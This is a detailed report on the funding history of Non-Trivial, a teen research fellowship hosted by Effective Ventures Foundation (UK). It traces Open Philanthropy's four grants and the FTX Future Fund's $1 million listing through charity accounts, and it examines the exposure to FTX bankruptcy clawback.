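# Non-Trivial's funding from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund

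## What is Non-Trivial, and how did grants reach it?

Non-Trivial is a free online programme for teenagers who want to work on large global problems, including the risks from advanced AI. Participants pick a problem, get guidance from mentors and spend about eight weeks on their own research or policy project. Peter McIntyre founded the programme and launched its first fellowship in December 2022. The programme has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Until April 2025, Non-Trivial was legally a project of a British charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or EV UK.

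Most of Non-Trivial's known funding came through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which recommended four grants totaling about $3.5 million between July 2022 and April 2025. The FTX Future Fund listed another $1 million in May 2022, six months before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. For nearly all of this period Non-Trivial was not a separate legal entity, so the money has to be traced through EV UK's accounts.

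### The programme from 2022 to 2026

McIntyre says he spent nearly five years at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to students and recent graduates, and set up its one-to-one advising and job board. Partway through, he left to help set up Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried (who later founded FTX), and run its operations. He returned to 80,000 Hours in 2018 and left again in early 2021.

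In *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, McIntyre invited people aged 14 to 20 to an eight-week online fellowship, with a $500 scholarship each and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects. Applicants needed no background in effective altruism. McIntyre addressed students worldwide but described the cohort as teenagers in the EU and the UK.

Non-Trivial, then a team of two, reported more than 25,000 applications less than a year after its first launch. It was looking for a head of fellowship to run a programme with a budget of about $1 million a year, and planned to have room for 700 fellows annually by the end of 2024. Below the job advert, a former fellow described how one team had spent the summer working on how leading AI companies could improve their information security and won first prize for its policy proposal.

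The plan for 700 fellows did not come off. In its review of 2024 Non-Trivial counted 161 people who had completed the fellowship in 2023 and 132 in 2024. In Non-Trivial's *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024) the advertised intake had been 200, still with a $500 scholarship. The growth came in a less selective stage below the fellowship, which 420 "finalists" completed in 2024 and which Non-Trivial then renamed the Research Foundations Program. (Some finalists may have gone on to become fellows, so the two counts cannot simply be added.)

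Applications also fell, from over 25,000 in the first year to roughly 10,000 in the second. A change in recruitment may partly explain this. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), the team spent that year setting up partnerships with prestigious school competitions, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, and hired Stefan Torges to run the fellowship.

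Non-Trivial's figures on the quality of its intake are self-reported, and some come from small samples. It reported that its 2024 fellows averaged 1558 on the SAT, the American university admissions test, compared with 1550 at Harvard, but only 61 fellows supplied a score. Its survey of past participants had a response rate of 36%. On its donation page, Non-Trivial advertises 450 fellows chosen from more than 40,000 applicants and an acceptance rate of 0.75%, although 450 out of 40,000 is about 1.1%.

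The scholarship for fellows had risen to $2,000 by July 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* page, which McIntyre edited that month. For 2026, competitive awards seem to have replaced the flat payment. Non-Trivial and Leaf's *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students* offered $1,000 project grants, for which fellows had to apply, and then scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000 for the few who reached a final "Research Scholars" stage.

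The programme is still running and now shares its management with Leaf, which teaches short online courses to a similar age group. Non-Trivial and Leaf reported that 3,823 people applied to the Research Foundations Program in 2026, 532 got in and 417 finished. The fellowship took 137 people from 26 countries, and 125 of them completed a project, slightly fewer than in 2024 and over a fifth fewer than in 2023. Fellows received $21,000 in project grants and $49,000 in scholarships and prizes. Running both programmes cost about $300,000, well under the $1 million budget of late 2023, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. The two organisations also have a new multi-year funder, Carina Initiatives.

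Jonah Boucher, a former high-school teacher, now leads Non-Trivial full-time with the title of CEO, and McIntyre is an adviser. The handover probably took place in 2025, since the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, listed McIntyre on its staff as a research scholar by November of that year. GovAI's *Peter McIntyre* describes him as Non-Trivial's founder and mentions no current role there.

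### A project inside a charity

Non-Trivial appears in early documents as "Non-Trivial Pursuits". According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*, it became a project of the charity during that year, with the aim of teaching young people about major global problems through an intensive eight-week course. EV UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists it twice, as Non-Trivial among the major projects and as Non-Trivial Pursuits among the smaller ones. The older name stayed in EV UK's tables of funds until 2025, and the Future Fund used it for the $1 million listing.

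EV UK was Non-Trivial's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that hosts a project, receives its grants and takes on its legal obligations. McIntyre ran the fellowship day to day, while EV UK's trustees were legally responsible for it. The arrangement extended to staff, and in late 2023 Non-Trivial told job applicants from abroad that Effective Ventures could sponsor their visas.

A grant "to Non-Trivial" was therefore normally a grant to EV UK, which the charity could spend only on Non-Trivial. Accountants call such money a restricted fund, and EV UK kept a separate one for each of its larger projects. In the year to June 2022, EV UK received £823,175 for the Non-Trivial Pursuits fund from a funder not named in the accounts, and spent only £12,361 of it before the year ended.

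The income reported for such a fund may differ from the total grants it received. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* explains that the charity charged its projects for their use of central services and recorded those charges as reductions in the projects' income rather than as spending. This is presumably why Non-Trivial's fund had an income of −£44,582 in the year to June 2025.

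In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all of EV UK's projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced the plan along with the organisation's settlements with the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies and their managers). Non-Trivial left on 11 April 2025, about seventeen months after the decision. In its last nine months inside EV UK, it received nearly 7,000 applications and ran two Research Foundations Programs for about 600 people.

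EV UK's accounts for that year include a grant of £305,889 to an institution named "Non-Trivial". This was very likely the project's own money being transferred to its new legal home, and another £118,093 remained in the fund at the end of June. EV UK gave no legal form, country or registration number for the recipient, so it is harder to establish what kind of body it was. In late 2025 Non-Trivial and Leaf were still describing a formal merger of their programmes as one possibility. By autumn 2026 Non-Trivial had come under Leaf Inc., a US 501(c)(3) charity, although the two kept separate programmes.

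Non-Trivial left EV UK in the same month that Open Philanthropy awarded its last grant. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) dates the award to April 2025 but does not give the day, so either EV UK or the new body could have received it. The negative income in EV UK's fund suggests that the new body did, since a grant of $916,374 would have far exceeded any charge for central services.

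### The two funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, investigates charities and recommends grants. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011. According to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*, Good Ventures' partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017. Non-Trivial's grants came from the part of Open Philanthropy that tries to get more people working on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or EV UK, giving it £14.4 million in the year to June 2024 alone. Two of EV UK's trustees in these years, Claire Zabel and Eli Rose, worked at Open Philanthropy.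 EV UK disclosed that both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions on EV UK projects, but it didn't name the projects.

The Future Fund lasted only from February to November 2022. It was part of the FTX Foundation, whose main donor was Bankman-Fried; Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. At its launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its first open call drew about 1,700 applications. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, and William MacAskill, a member of its small team, were both trustees of EV UK at the time.

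### How to read a grant record

Open Philanthropy's public record of the grant, *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023), gives a focus area, an organisation, an amount ($315,894), an award date (May 2023) and a brief description. It lists Non-Trivial as the organisation, although Non-Trivial was still part of EV UK at the time.

Other grant records name the sponsor. Open Philanthropy described a $5 million grant to the Atlas Fellowship, another programme for high-school students, as going "via the Centre for Effective Altruism", EV UK's former name. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF UK, May 2024)* (2024) lists the Effective Ventures Foundation as the organisation, even though the money was for one of its projects. Open Philanthropy's labelling evidently varied, so the lack of a sponsor's name on Non-Trivial's record does not indicate that the money took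 another route.

An award is a decision to give money, which may be paid weeks or months later, in instalments, or not at all if something goes wrong. Even the date of the decision can be unclear. The record of the spinout grant has May 2024 in its title and July 2024 as its award date. EV UK's accounts do not establish when a grant was paid, because the charity counted a grant as income once it was entitled to the money, whether or not the cash had arrived. On 30 June 2024, Open Philanthropy still owed the charity £1,823,031 that had already been counted as income.

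Listings can also change. In 2022 a reader of the Future Fund's launch announcement pointed out that a $470,000 grant to another organisation, Charity Entrepreneurship, had been on the Fund's website on 31 August but had since disappeared. Confirming that the listed $1 million was paid therefore requires evidence from outside the list.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each publish a page for the same award, because one recommends the grant and the other pays it, so anyone adding up the grants on both sites will count it twice. Some grants are also in sterling. Open Philanthropy recorded one to Non-Trivial as £1,019,088, or about $1,264,691 "at the time of conversion", which implies a rate of $1.24 to the pound. Converting the dollar figure back at a later rate will not give the amount EV UK received in pounds.

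## What did Open Philanthropy give, and why did it stop?

Open Philanthropy's four grants to Non-Trivial totalled $3,501,959, counting each award once. The support ended because Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the grants, decided to stop funding high-school programmes. Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for Non-Trivial still wanted someone to fund it.

### The four grants

| Award date | Original amount | In dollars | Stated purpose |
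|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | £766,380 plus $64,800 | about $1,005,000 | General support |
| May 2023 | $315,894 | $315,894 | Online fellowship |
| October 2023 | £1,019,088 | $1,264,691 | Online fellowship |
| April 2025 | $916,374 | $916,374 | Online fellowship and scholarships, over two years (exit grant) |
| **Total** | | **$3,501,959** | |

The total is less exact than it looks because Open Philanthropy gave only an approximate dollar figure for the July 2022 grant, which it seems to have rounded to the nearest thousand. That figure implies an exchange rate of about $1.23 to the pound.

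About 45% of the money, $1,580,585, came from two awards made five months apart in 2023. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program (October 2023)* presents the October grant as a follow-up to the May grant but gives no reason for the short interval. FTX had collapsed in November 2022, so the 2023 grants may have replaced money that Non-Trivial had expected from the Future Fund.

The July 2022 grant was for general support, which a grantee can normally spend on anything it does. McIntyre had not yet launched the fellowship. It was established by May 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave the next two grants specifically for it. The change probably made little practical difference, because the fellowship was Non-Trivial's main activity and EV UK could spend either kind of grant only on Non-Trivial. Good Ventures described the April 2025 grant both ways, as funding for the fellowship and scholarship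 programme and as "operational support".

### An earlier grant to McIntyre

Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of £142,793 (about $165,257) to McIntyre personally, for a retreat for members of the effective altruism community and for "an early-stage project aimed at introducing high school students to EA". Open Philanthropy did not name the project, but it was almost certainly Non-Trivial or a forerunner of it. The total above excludes this grant because Open Philanthropy did not say how much of it went on the retreat. Including the full grant would raise the total to $3,667,216.

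The award probably dates from 2021. It appears in Open Philanthropy's grants database next to grants with that year in their titles, and McIntyre left 80,000 Hours early in 2021. But the exchange rate doesn't fit. The two amounts imply about $1.16 to the pound, and the pound was worth more than $1.30 throughout 2021. It fell to $1.16 in September 2022, but by then Open Philanthropy had already awarded Non-Trivial about $1 million and would have been unlikely to call it an early-stage project. The euro was worth about $1.16 in the autumn of 2021, so one guess is that someone typed a pound sign instead of a euro sign.

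### How the stated purpose changed

Open Philanthropy described the July 2022 grant as part of its work on "growing and empowering the EA community" on the page that Good Ventures published, and as part of its support for "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction" on its own site.

Open Philanthropy says the team behind the grant, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.) Open Philanthropy seems to have updated a standard sentence on its older grant pages without changing the rest. The page for McIntyre's personal grant also has the newer wording, even though that grant paid for a retreat for effective altruists and a project to introduce teenagers to effective altruism. The new wording is therefore weak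 evidence that Open Philanthropy changed what it wanted from Non-Trivial.

In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy had asked for programmes that covered effective altruism, rationality, global catastrophic risks, longtermism or related topics, and that put interested young people in touch with people already working on those risks. It particularly encouraged ideas that could reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year, or that would reach people with few other ways into these circles. A free online fellowship with applicants from around the world fitted that description well. Open Philanthropy named SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented high-school students, as one example of an existing programme, and SPARC later lost its funding as well.

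### Good Ventures leaves high-school programmes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the immediately affected grantees. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes (Tremlett 2024, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*).

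Non-Trivial identified high-school programmes as one of them on 17 December 2024, when it told readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that it faced an unexpected funding gap after "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs". The grant records support this account. In August 2024, two months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended $180,000 for SPARC. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* calls that award an "exit grant", the same term the foundation later used for Non-Trivial.

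Good Ventures said it withdrew because it had expanded quickly into new areas, each of which took up its leaders' attention, and this had "stretched us too thin". It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It said that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and that it had made the choice itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

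Moskovitz went further in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), the EA Forum post in which Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had shared the news. Several commenters suspected that Good Ventures was mainly trying to avoid bad publicity. Moskovitz replied that this view was too narrow, because a funder also spends "energy, attention, stress, political influence", and has less of these to spare than money. He felt responsible for whatever his grantees did, and could not know them all. He wrote that the cuts had focused on areas that combined "low conviction" with "highest pain potential".

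Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, a grantee that had lost its funding, thought talk of limited capacity was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not consider the work valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Moskovitz answered that he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. He would not discuss individual decisions because he expected more detail to give critics more to attack.

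These exchanges were about research on digital minds, animal welfare and the rationality community (a movement centred on the website LessWrong and concerned with clear reasoning). Nobody in the thread discussed high-school programmes. Moskovitz's comments are the fullest account of his thinking, but applying them to Non-Trivial requires inference. He may have lacked conviction about high-school outreach, expected it to cause trouble, or both.

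Good Ventures did not object to all outreach to young people. Later in 2024, in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*, the team that had funded Non-Trivial wrote that support for effective altruism groups at universities "is not an area Good Ventures is exiting". The team handed those groups over to the Centre for Effective Altruism, partly because they took a lot of energy to fund well, and stopped paying undergraduates to organise them, but the groups still had a funder. Many of Non-Trivial's participants, by contrast, were minors, and a funder might well feel more responsible for a programme that works with children, though neither Good Ventures' announcement nor Moskovitz's comments mention this.

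### A favourable assessment and an exit grant

Non-Trivial's December 2024 post included an endorsement from its lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, whom it did not name. The grantmaker thought Non-Trivial was filling "a pretty neglected niche" and said, "I would like to see them get funded." The grantmaker also said that, by Open Philanthropy's own estimates, the programme met the funder's standard for cost-effectiveness.

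The endorsement is limited as evidence because it appeared in a fundraising appeal, and because the bar was for "this kind of outreach work", which may differ from the one Open Philanthropy used for other grants. The estimates must also have relied heavily on indirect signs of success. Non-Trivial itself said that its impact was hard to assess, because most participants would need several years before they could work on the problems it cared about. It instead used measures such as satisfaction surveys and university admissions. Fellows' average likelihood of recommending the programme rose from 8.5 out of 10 in 2023 to 9.0 in 2024, but the share of those admitted to university who got into a top-ten or Ivy League institution fell from 67% to 43%. Each percentage covers fewer than 50 people.

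Even so, six months after Good Ventures' announcement, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who knew the programme well was willing to recommend it to other donors. This is compatible with Good Ventures' stated reasons, because it was trying to save its leaders' time and attention, while a cost-effectiveness estimate measures how much good a grant does for the money. Moskovitz had said on the EA Forum that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than go on feeling responsible for work he had doubts about. He had also written that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it. A good estimate from Open Philanthropy's staff would therefore not have been enough to keep Good Ventures funding a programme like Non-Trivial.

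The grantmaker was also acting with the foundation's knowledge. Good Ventures had said it hoped other donors would take over some of the work, and Berger had invited them to get in touch. Berger also apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise" and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk". Non-Trivial was a clear example of such reliance.

Non-Trivial had enough money to operate through most of 2025 and asked for two further sums. It needed donors to commit about $360,000 before 1 March 2025 so that it could take another 100 fellows that year, and it sought about $1 million for its core operations in 2026. It wanted early commitments for 2026 because it would start deciding on programmes and partnerships in the second quarter of 2025, and because uncertainty made it harder to keep staff.

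With minimal funding in 2025, Non-Trivial planned to have three core staff at the end of the year and take 500 people into the Research Foundations Program, 50 into the fellowship and 6 into the final Research Scholars stage. Its baseline plan had the same number of staff but raised those places to 800, 150 and 12. The most ambitious plan added two staff but no more places. Non-Trivial could therefore triple the fellowship without hiring anyone, for about $3,600 per extra fellow.

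The exit grant of $916,374 came four months after the appeal and was about five times the size of SPARC's. Good Ventures meant it to last two years, which is about $458,000 a year if spread evenly. That is less than half of the $1 million Non-Trivial had asked for in 2026, but it would have covered the roughly $300,000 that the two programmes cost that year.

In a 1 October 2025 update to Berger's post, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of the areas it had left, including digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and a few smaller areas such as futurism. High-school programmes were not among the examples. Open Philanthropy added that it was working with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising opportunities even when Good Ventures was not interested, so Non-Trivial could still receive another grant funded by a different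 donor.

### Replacement money

The largest replacement grant with a known amount came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism community. The fund gave about $394,000 in October 2024 for an extra 100 students, each with a $2,000 scholarship, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers*. Longterm Wiki is an aggregator, and its figure is rounded. EA Funds' *Grants Database* is the primary record for the exact amount and date.

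This grant looks very much like a response to the $360,000 appeal, since both were for 100 more students and the amounts are within 10% of each other. But Non-Trivial made its appeal in December, two months after the date Longterm Wiki gives for the grant. Longterm Wiki may have turned a quarterly date into the first month of the quarter, in which case the grant could have followed the appeal. Otherwise, Non-Trivial already had the grant in December and was asking for a further 100 places.

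Non-Trivial seems to have found the money for a larger fellowship in 2025. In *Fellowship*, its appeal to parents, Non-Trivial counts 450 fellows over its first three years. Subtracting the 293 who completed the fellowship in 2023 and 2024 leaves 157. Some of those were probably earlier fellows who dropped out, but the number is much closer to the 150 in the baseline plan than to the 50 in the minimal one.

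Small donors have contributed little by comparison. At least one reader of the December post, who had met Non-Trivial's students while working at 80,000 Hours, replied that they had donated. The appeal to parents of former fellows had a goal of $50,000 to support 20 fellows in 2026 at $2,500 each. By May 2026 it had raised $4,260.

As of April 2026, Longterm Wiki listed no grant to Non-Trivial after the exit grant of April 2025. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Future Fund's $1 million. It also includes nothing from Carina Initiatives, Non-Trivial's new funder.

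## Did the Future Fund's $1 million grant arrive?

The grant probably arrived, but Non-Trivial did not keep the money. The best explanation of EV UK's accounts is that the Future Fund paid the full $1 million by the end of June 2022, and that EV UK took it out of Non-Trivial's fund after FTX collapsed. No public document confirms this, and an Open Philanthropy grant of almost the same size makes the figures hard to interpret.

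### The listing

The Future Fund dated the grant May 2022. In its first public update on its grantmaking, with figures up to mid-June, the Future Fund (2022) listed "$1M to Non-trivial Pursuits". The grant was for an outreach project to teach students about their career options, build their skills and help them plan careers working on the world's most pressing problems. It came from the fund's open call, which funded 69 applications, 14 of them for $500,000 or more.

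The fund counted this grant among those it had already made and gave a separate figure of about $25 million for grants it was likely to make soon, so the decision on Non-Trivial was probably final by mid-June. But the fund did not say which of its grants it had paid.

According to the EA Forum's topic page on Non-Trivial, the programme had "received $1 million in funding from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy" by July 2022. This could mean $1 million from each funder or $1 million between them.

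The page's edit history shows how the ambiguity arose. The sentence originally credited only the Future Fund and cited the fund's grants page. An editor later added Open Philanthropy, citing its July 2022 grant, but left the amount at $1 million. Open Philanthropy's grant alone was worth about $1 million, so the editor should have raised the total to about $2 million. The sentence is also poor evidence that the Future Fund paid, because the only source for its share was the fund's own listing.

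### Non-Trivial's fund in the accounts

EV UK's audited accounts are a better test because they list Non-Trivial's restricted fund separately. The figures for the two middle years below come from the accounts for the year to June 2024 (Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), 2025).

| Year to 30 June | Opening balance | Income | Spending | Transfers | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £0 | £823,175 | £12,361 | £0 | £810,814 |
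| 2023 | £810,814 | £201,214 | £818,442 | £0 | £193,585 |
| 2024 | £193,585 | £1,044,735 | £556,493 | £0 | £681,827 |
| 2025 | £681,827 | −£44,582 | £501,328 | −£17,824 | £118,093 |

Open Philanthropy's October 2023 grant of £1,019,088 would explain the 2024 income, which is within £26,000 of that amount. The 2025 transfer went to the Centre for Effective Altruism to help pay for a conference.

The £305,889 that EV UK granted to the newly independent Non-Trivial in 2025 may not have been the project's own money. It was probably the $394,000 grant that the EA Infrastructure Fund, then part of EV UK, gave Non-Trivial for extra students. The two amounts are about equal at $1.29 to the pound, a normal rate for that year. If the £305,889 had instead come out of the project's own fund, Non-Trivial would have spent only £195,439 on everything else that year, compared with £556,493 the year before.

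Non-Trivial's fund had a total income of £2,024,542 over the four years, slightly less than the total of about £2.09 million from Open Philanthropy's three grants between July 2022 and October 2023. The income figure is net of EV UK's central charges, so the fund could have received somewhat more. But if it had also received and kept the Future Fund's $1 million, those charges would have to be almost £900,000, nearly half of what Non-Trivial spent in those years. The Future Fund's money therefore either never entered this fund or entered and later left it.

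### Whose money was the £823,175?

The answer depends mostly on the source of the first year's income. The two possible sources are the Future Fund's $1 million and Open Philanthropy's grant of £766,380 plus $64,800, or about £820,000, which are nearly equal in size. The Open Philanthropy grant has an award date of July 2022, so it should belong to the following year.

The exchange rate suggests that the £823,175 came from the Future Fund. EV UK converted foreign money at the rate on the day of the transaction, and £823,175 is $1 million at about $1.215 to the pound. The pound traded around that level in the middle and at the end of June 2022. For Open Philanthropy's grant to come to £823,175, the dollar part would need a rate of about $1.14, and the pound did not fall that low until September. At the June rate, Open Philanthropy's grant is about £3,500 short. This is not conclusive, because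 a small donation from someone else could have made up the difference.

The money that Open Philanthropy owed EV UK is stronger evidence. EV UK counted grants as income before the cash arrived, so it could have recorded the July grant early. If it had, Open Philanthropy would have owed it about £820,000 at the end of June. The accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) for the year to June 2023 put the debt at that date at only £164,464. That matches, to the pound, the year's income of a separate fund for distributing books, which Open Philanthropy also supported. None of the debt seems to have been for Non-Trivial.

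Open Philanthropy could still be the source if it paid in cash before July. Its award dates are not always reliable, as the spinout grant shows. Its dollar figure for the Non-Trivial grant implies an exchange rate of about $1.227 to the pound. The pound was below that throughout July 2022 but not in late June. Open Philanthropy may therefore have settled the grant, and perhaps paid it, earlier than its records suggest.

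Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported £1,478,708 in donations from the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, in the year to June 2022. That was enough to cover the £823,175, but the charity did not say which projects the donations were for.

The following year's accounts include a ring-fenced fund into which EV UK put "all funding received from FTX Foundation" after FTX failed. Most of that money later went to the FTX estate. The fund took in £3,580,291, but the FTX Foundation had given only £2,766,546 that year. The other £813,745 presumably came from earlier gifts. It is within £3,000 of the £810,814 that Non-Trivial's fund held in June 2022, so Non-Trivial's balance may have come from FTX. But the match could be a coincidence, and this explanation works only if EV UK had already spent nearly all of the other £655,000 or so that FTX had given before July 2022.

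If EV UK did take the money from Non-Trivial's fund, that would also explain the fund's low income in the year to June 2023. Open Philanthropy awarded Non-Trivial about £820,000 in July 2022 and about £250,000 in May 2023, but the fund's income was only £201,214. Subtracting £813,745 from the two grants leaves about £256,000, which is £55,000 more than the fund's income. Central charges could account for the difference.

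The method would also fit EV UK's bookkeeping. EV UK recorded the money entering the ring-fenced fund as income, not as a transfer, so it may have recorded the matching deduction as a reduction in another fund's income. It later emptied the ring-fenced fund the same way, recording the remaining £274,451 as negative income.

A simpler explanation of the low income, however, is that Open Philanthropy's first grant was already in the 2022 figure, leaving only the May 2023 grant to count in 2023. That grant, less about £50,000 in central charges, also comes to roughly £201,000. The fund's own figures therefore cannot establish the source of the £823,175, but the evidence from outside the fund (the exchange rate, the small debt and the extra money in the ring-fenced fund) makes the Future Fund more likely.

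### Trustees with ties to the funders

The total for FTX's gifts is public only because one of EV UK's trustees also ran the FTX Foundation. Charities have to disclose dealings with organisations that their trustees run or strongly influence, and EV UK gave the figure in its note on such dealings. It described the trustee as the foundation's chief executive but did not name him. He was evidently Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, who had joined EV UK's board in July 2021.

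EV UK did not disclose in its 2022 or 2023 accounts that another trustee, William MacAskill, had a role at the Future Fund. The 2022 note does mention £35 in royalties from one of his books. Whether EV UK should have disclosed the role depends on how much influence MacAskill had over the Future Fund's decisions.

The larger omission concerned Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who worked there, was a trustee of EV UK throughout the year to June 2022, but EV UK stated in that year's accounts that it had no other related-party transactions to report. A year later, it disclosed that Zabel was a programme director at Open Philanthropy, which had given it £38,285,688 in the earlier year, about 26 times as much as FTX.

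Zabel's colleague Eli Rose joined the board in February 2024, shortly before Zabel left. Rose was one of three trustees in the year Non-Trivial became independent and received its exit grant.

EV UK did not say whether any of these people took part in decisions about Non-Trivial's grants. In its 2023 accounts, it described a register of conflicts of interest and a rule that every board meeting should open with a request to disclose them. Beckstead headed the Future Fund and sat on EV UK's board, so EV UK would probably have noticed if a $1 million grant to one of its projects had not arrived.

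### The other possibilities

The Future Fund may have paid after June 2022. FTX gave EV UK nearly twice as much in the following year as in the year before, presumably all of it before the bankruptcy in November. If Non-Trivial's $1 million was part of this, EV UK could have put it straight into the ring-fenced fund, and it would never have appeared in Non-Trivial's own figures. The £823,175 would then have to be Open Philanthropy's money, paid before its official award date.

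Another possibility is that the money went to EV US, the American charity. FTX's money for two other programmes for young people, the Atlas Fellowship and Project Solve, went to EV US while EV UK paid some of the costs. When EV US ring-fenced what was left, EV UK had to cover deficits of £1,403,659 and £137,524 from its general funds. Non-Trivial's fund had no such deficit.

EV UK published two sets of figures for the year to June 2022, first including EV US and later excluding it. Non-Trivial's income is the same in both, so EV US had recorded no income for Non-Trivial by then. EV UK's later accounts exclude EV US, so they don't show whether EV US received a payment for Non-Trivial after that date.

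The Future Fund listed this grant under Non-Trivial's name, which suggests that it didn't pay an individual instead of a charity. It listed its grants to individuals under their own names, including $300,000 to Ray Amjad to find talented young people around the world.

Nothing in the accounts suggests a partial payment. The £823,175 matches the full $1 million, so if the Future Fund had paid only part of it, another donor would have had to give almost exactly the rest. But the accounts would not show a first instalment paid after June 2022, because EV UK did not break down the ring-fenced money by project.

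Finally, the Future Fund may never have paid. EV UK reported that money it had expected from the FTX Foundation for a property in Oxford never came. It made no similar statement about Non-Trivial, but this is weak evidence that the grant arrived. EV UK mentioned the missing money only to explain why the property's fund was in deficit, and Non-Trivial's fund would have stayed in credit without FTX's money because it had grants from Open Philanthropy.

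## What did the FTX collapse and the threat of clawback mean for Non-Trivial?

The collapse probably cost Non-Trivial $1 million, but the programme kept running on Open Philanthropy's money. Any claim for the return of the grant would have been against EV UK, not Non-Trivial. EV UK settled with the FTX estate in November 2023 by repaying everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

### The collapse

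The Future Fund's team resigned on the evening of 10 November 2022, US time, and FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware the next day. Nick Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their regret that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

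According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023), some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, while others were trying to return theirs before a court ordered them to. The Future Fund had probably paid Non-Trivial's grant by June 2022, in which case Non-Trivial risked being ordered to return it.

### Two routes to recovery

A bankrupt company's estate can undo some of the payments the company made before it failed and share the recovered money among the creditors. Within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the rules to worried grantees in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The estate had two main ways to recover payments.

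The first covers "preferences", payments that favour one creditor over the others shortly before a bankruptcy. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 547* (2024), the estate can recover a payment made in the 90 days before the filing if it settled an existing debt, the company was insolvent at the time, and the creditor got more than it would have in a liquidation. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. A grant awarded in May and paid by early August fell outside this window.

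A late payment would have been riskier, because if the Future Fund had made a binding promise in May and paid in September, the estate could have argued that the payment settled a debt. The window is also a full year for creditors who are "insiders" of the bankrupt company. Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and sat on EV UK's board, so the estate might have tried to treat EV UK as an insider, though nothing public suggests that it did.

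The second route covers "fraudulent transfers" and goes back two years, so it included any payment from May 2022. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the estate can recover a payment if the company intended to cheat its creditors or, regardless of intent, if the company was insolvent at the time and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return.

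A charitable grant is easy to challenge under the second version of this test, because the donor gets nothing of financial value back. One reader of the counsel's post suggested that FTX's grants had bought it a better reputation, but thought the argument cynical. The law protects many ordinary charitable gifts from this version of the test, but only if they come from a "natural person", which an FTX company was not. Recipients who acted in good faith can keep what they received only to the extent that they gave the company something of value in exchange, and teaching teenagers about global problems would not have counted.

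The estate would still have had to prove that the paying company was insolvent when it made the grant, because the law presumes insolvency only for the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing.

### The payer and the recipient

It is unclear whether the payer was bankrupt. The filing covered 134 companies, but the foundation's main legal entity, FTX Foundation Inc., does not seem to have been one of them. EV UK stated in its accounts that the FTX Foundation had filed for bankruptcy, but this was probably loose wording. The Future Fund also paid some grants through other channels, including its board members' charitable accounts.

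Even so, a grant was not safe from clawback. If a bankrupt FTX company had given the money to the foundation, the estate could in principle have tried to recover it from the next recipient. But the estate would have had to show where the foundation's money came from, and a later recipient may have stronger defences than the first.

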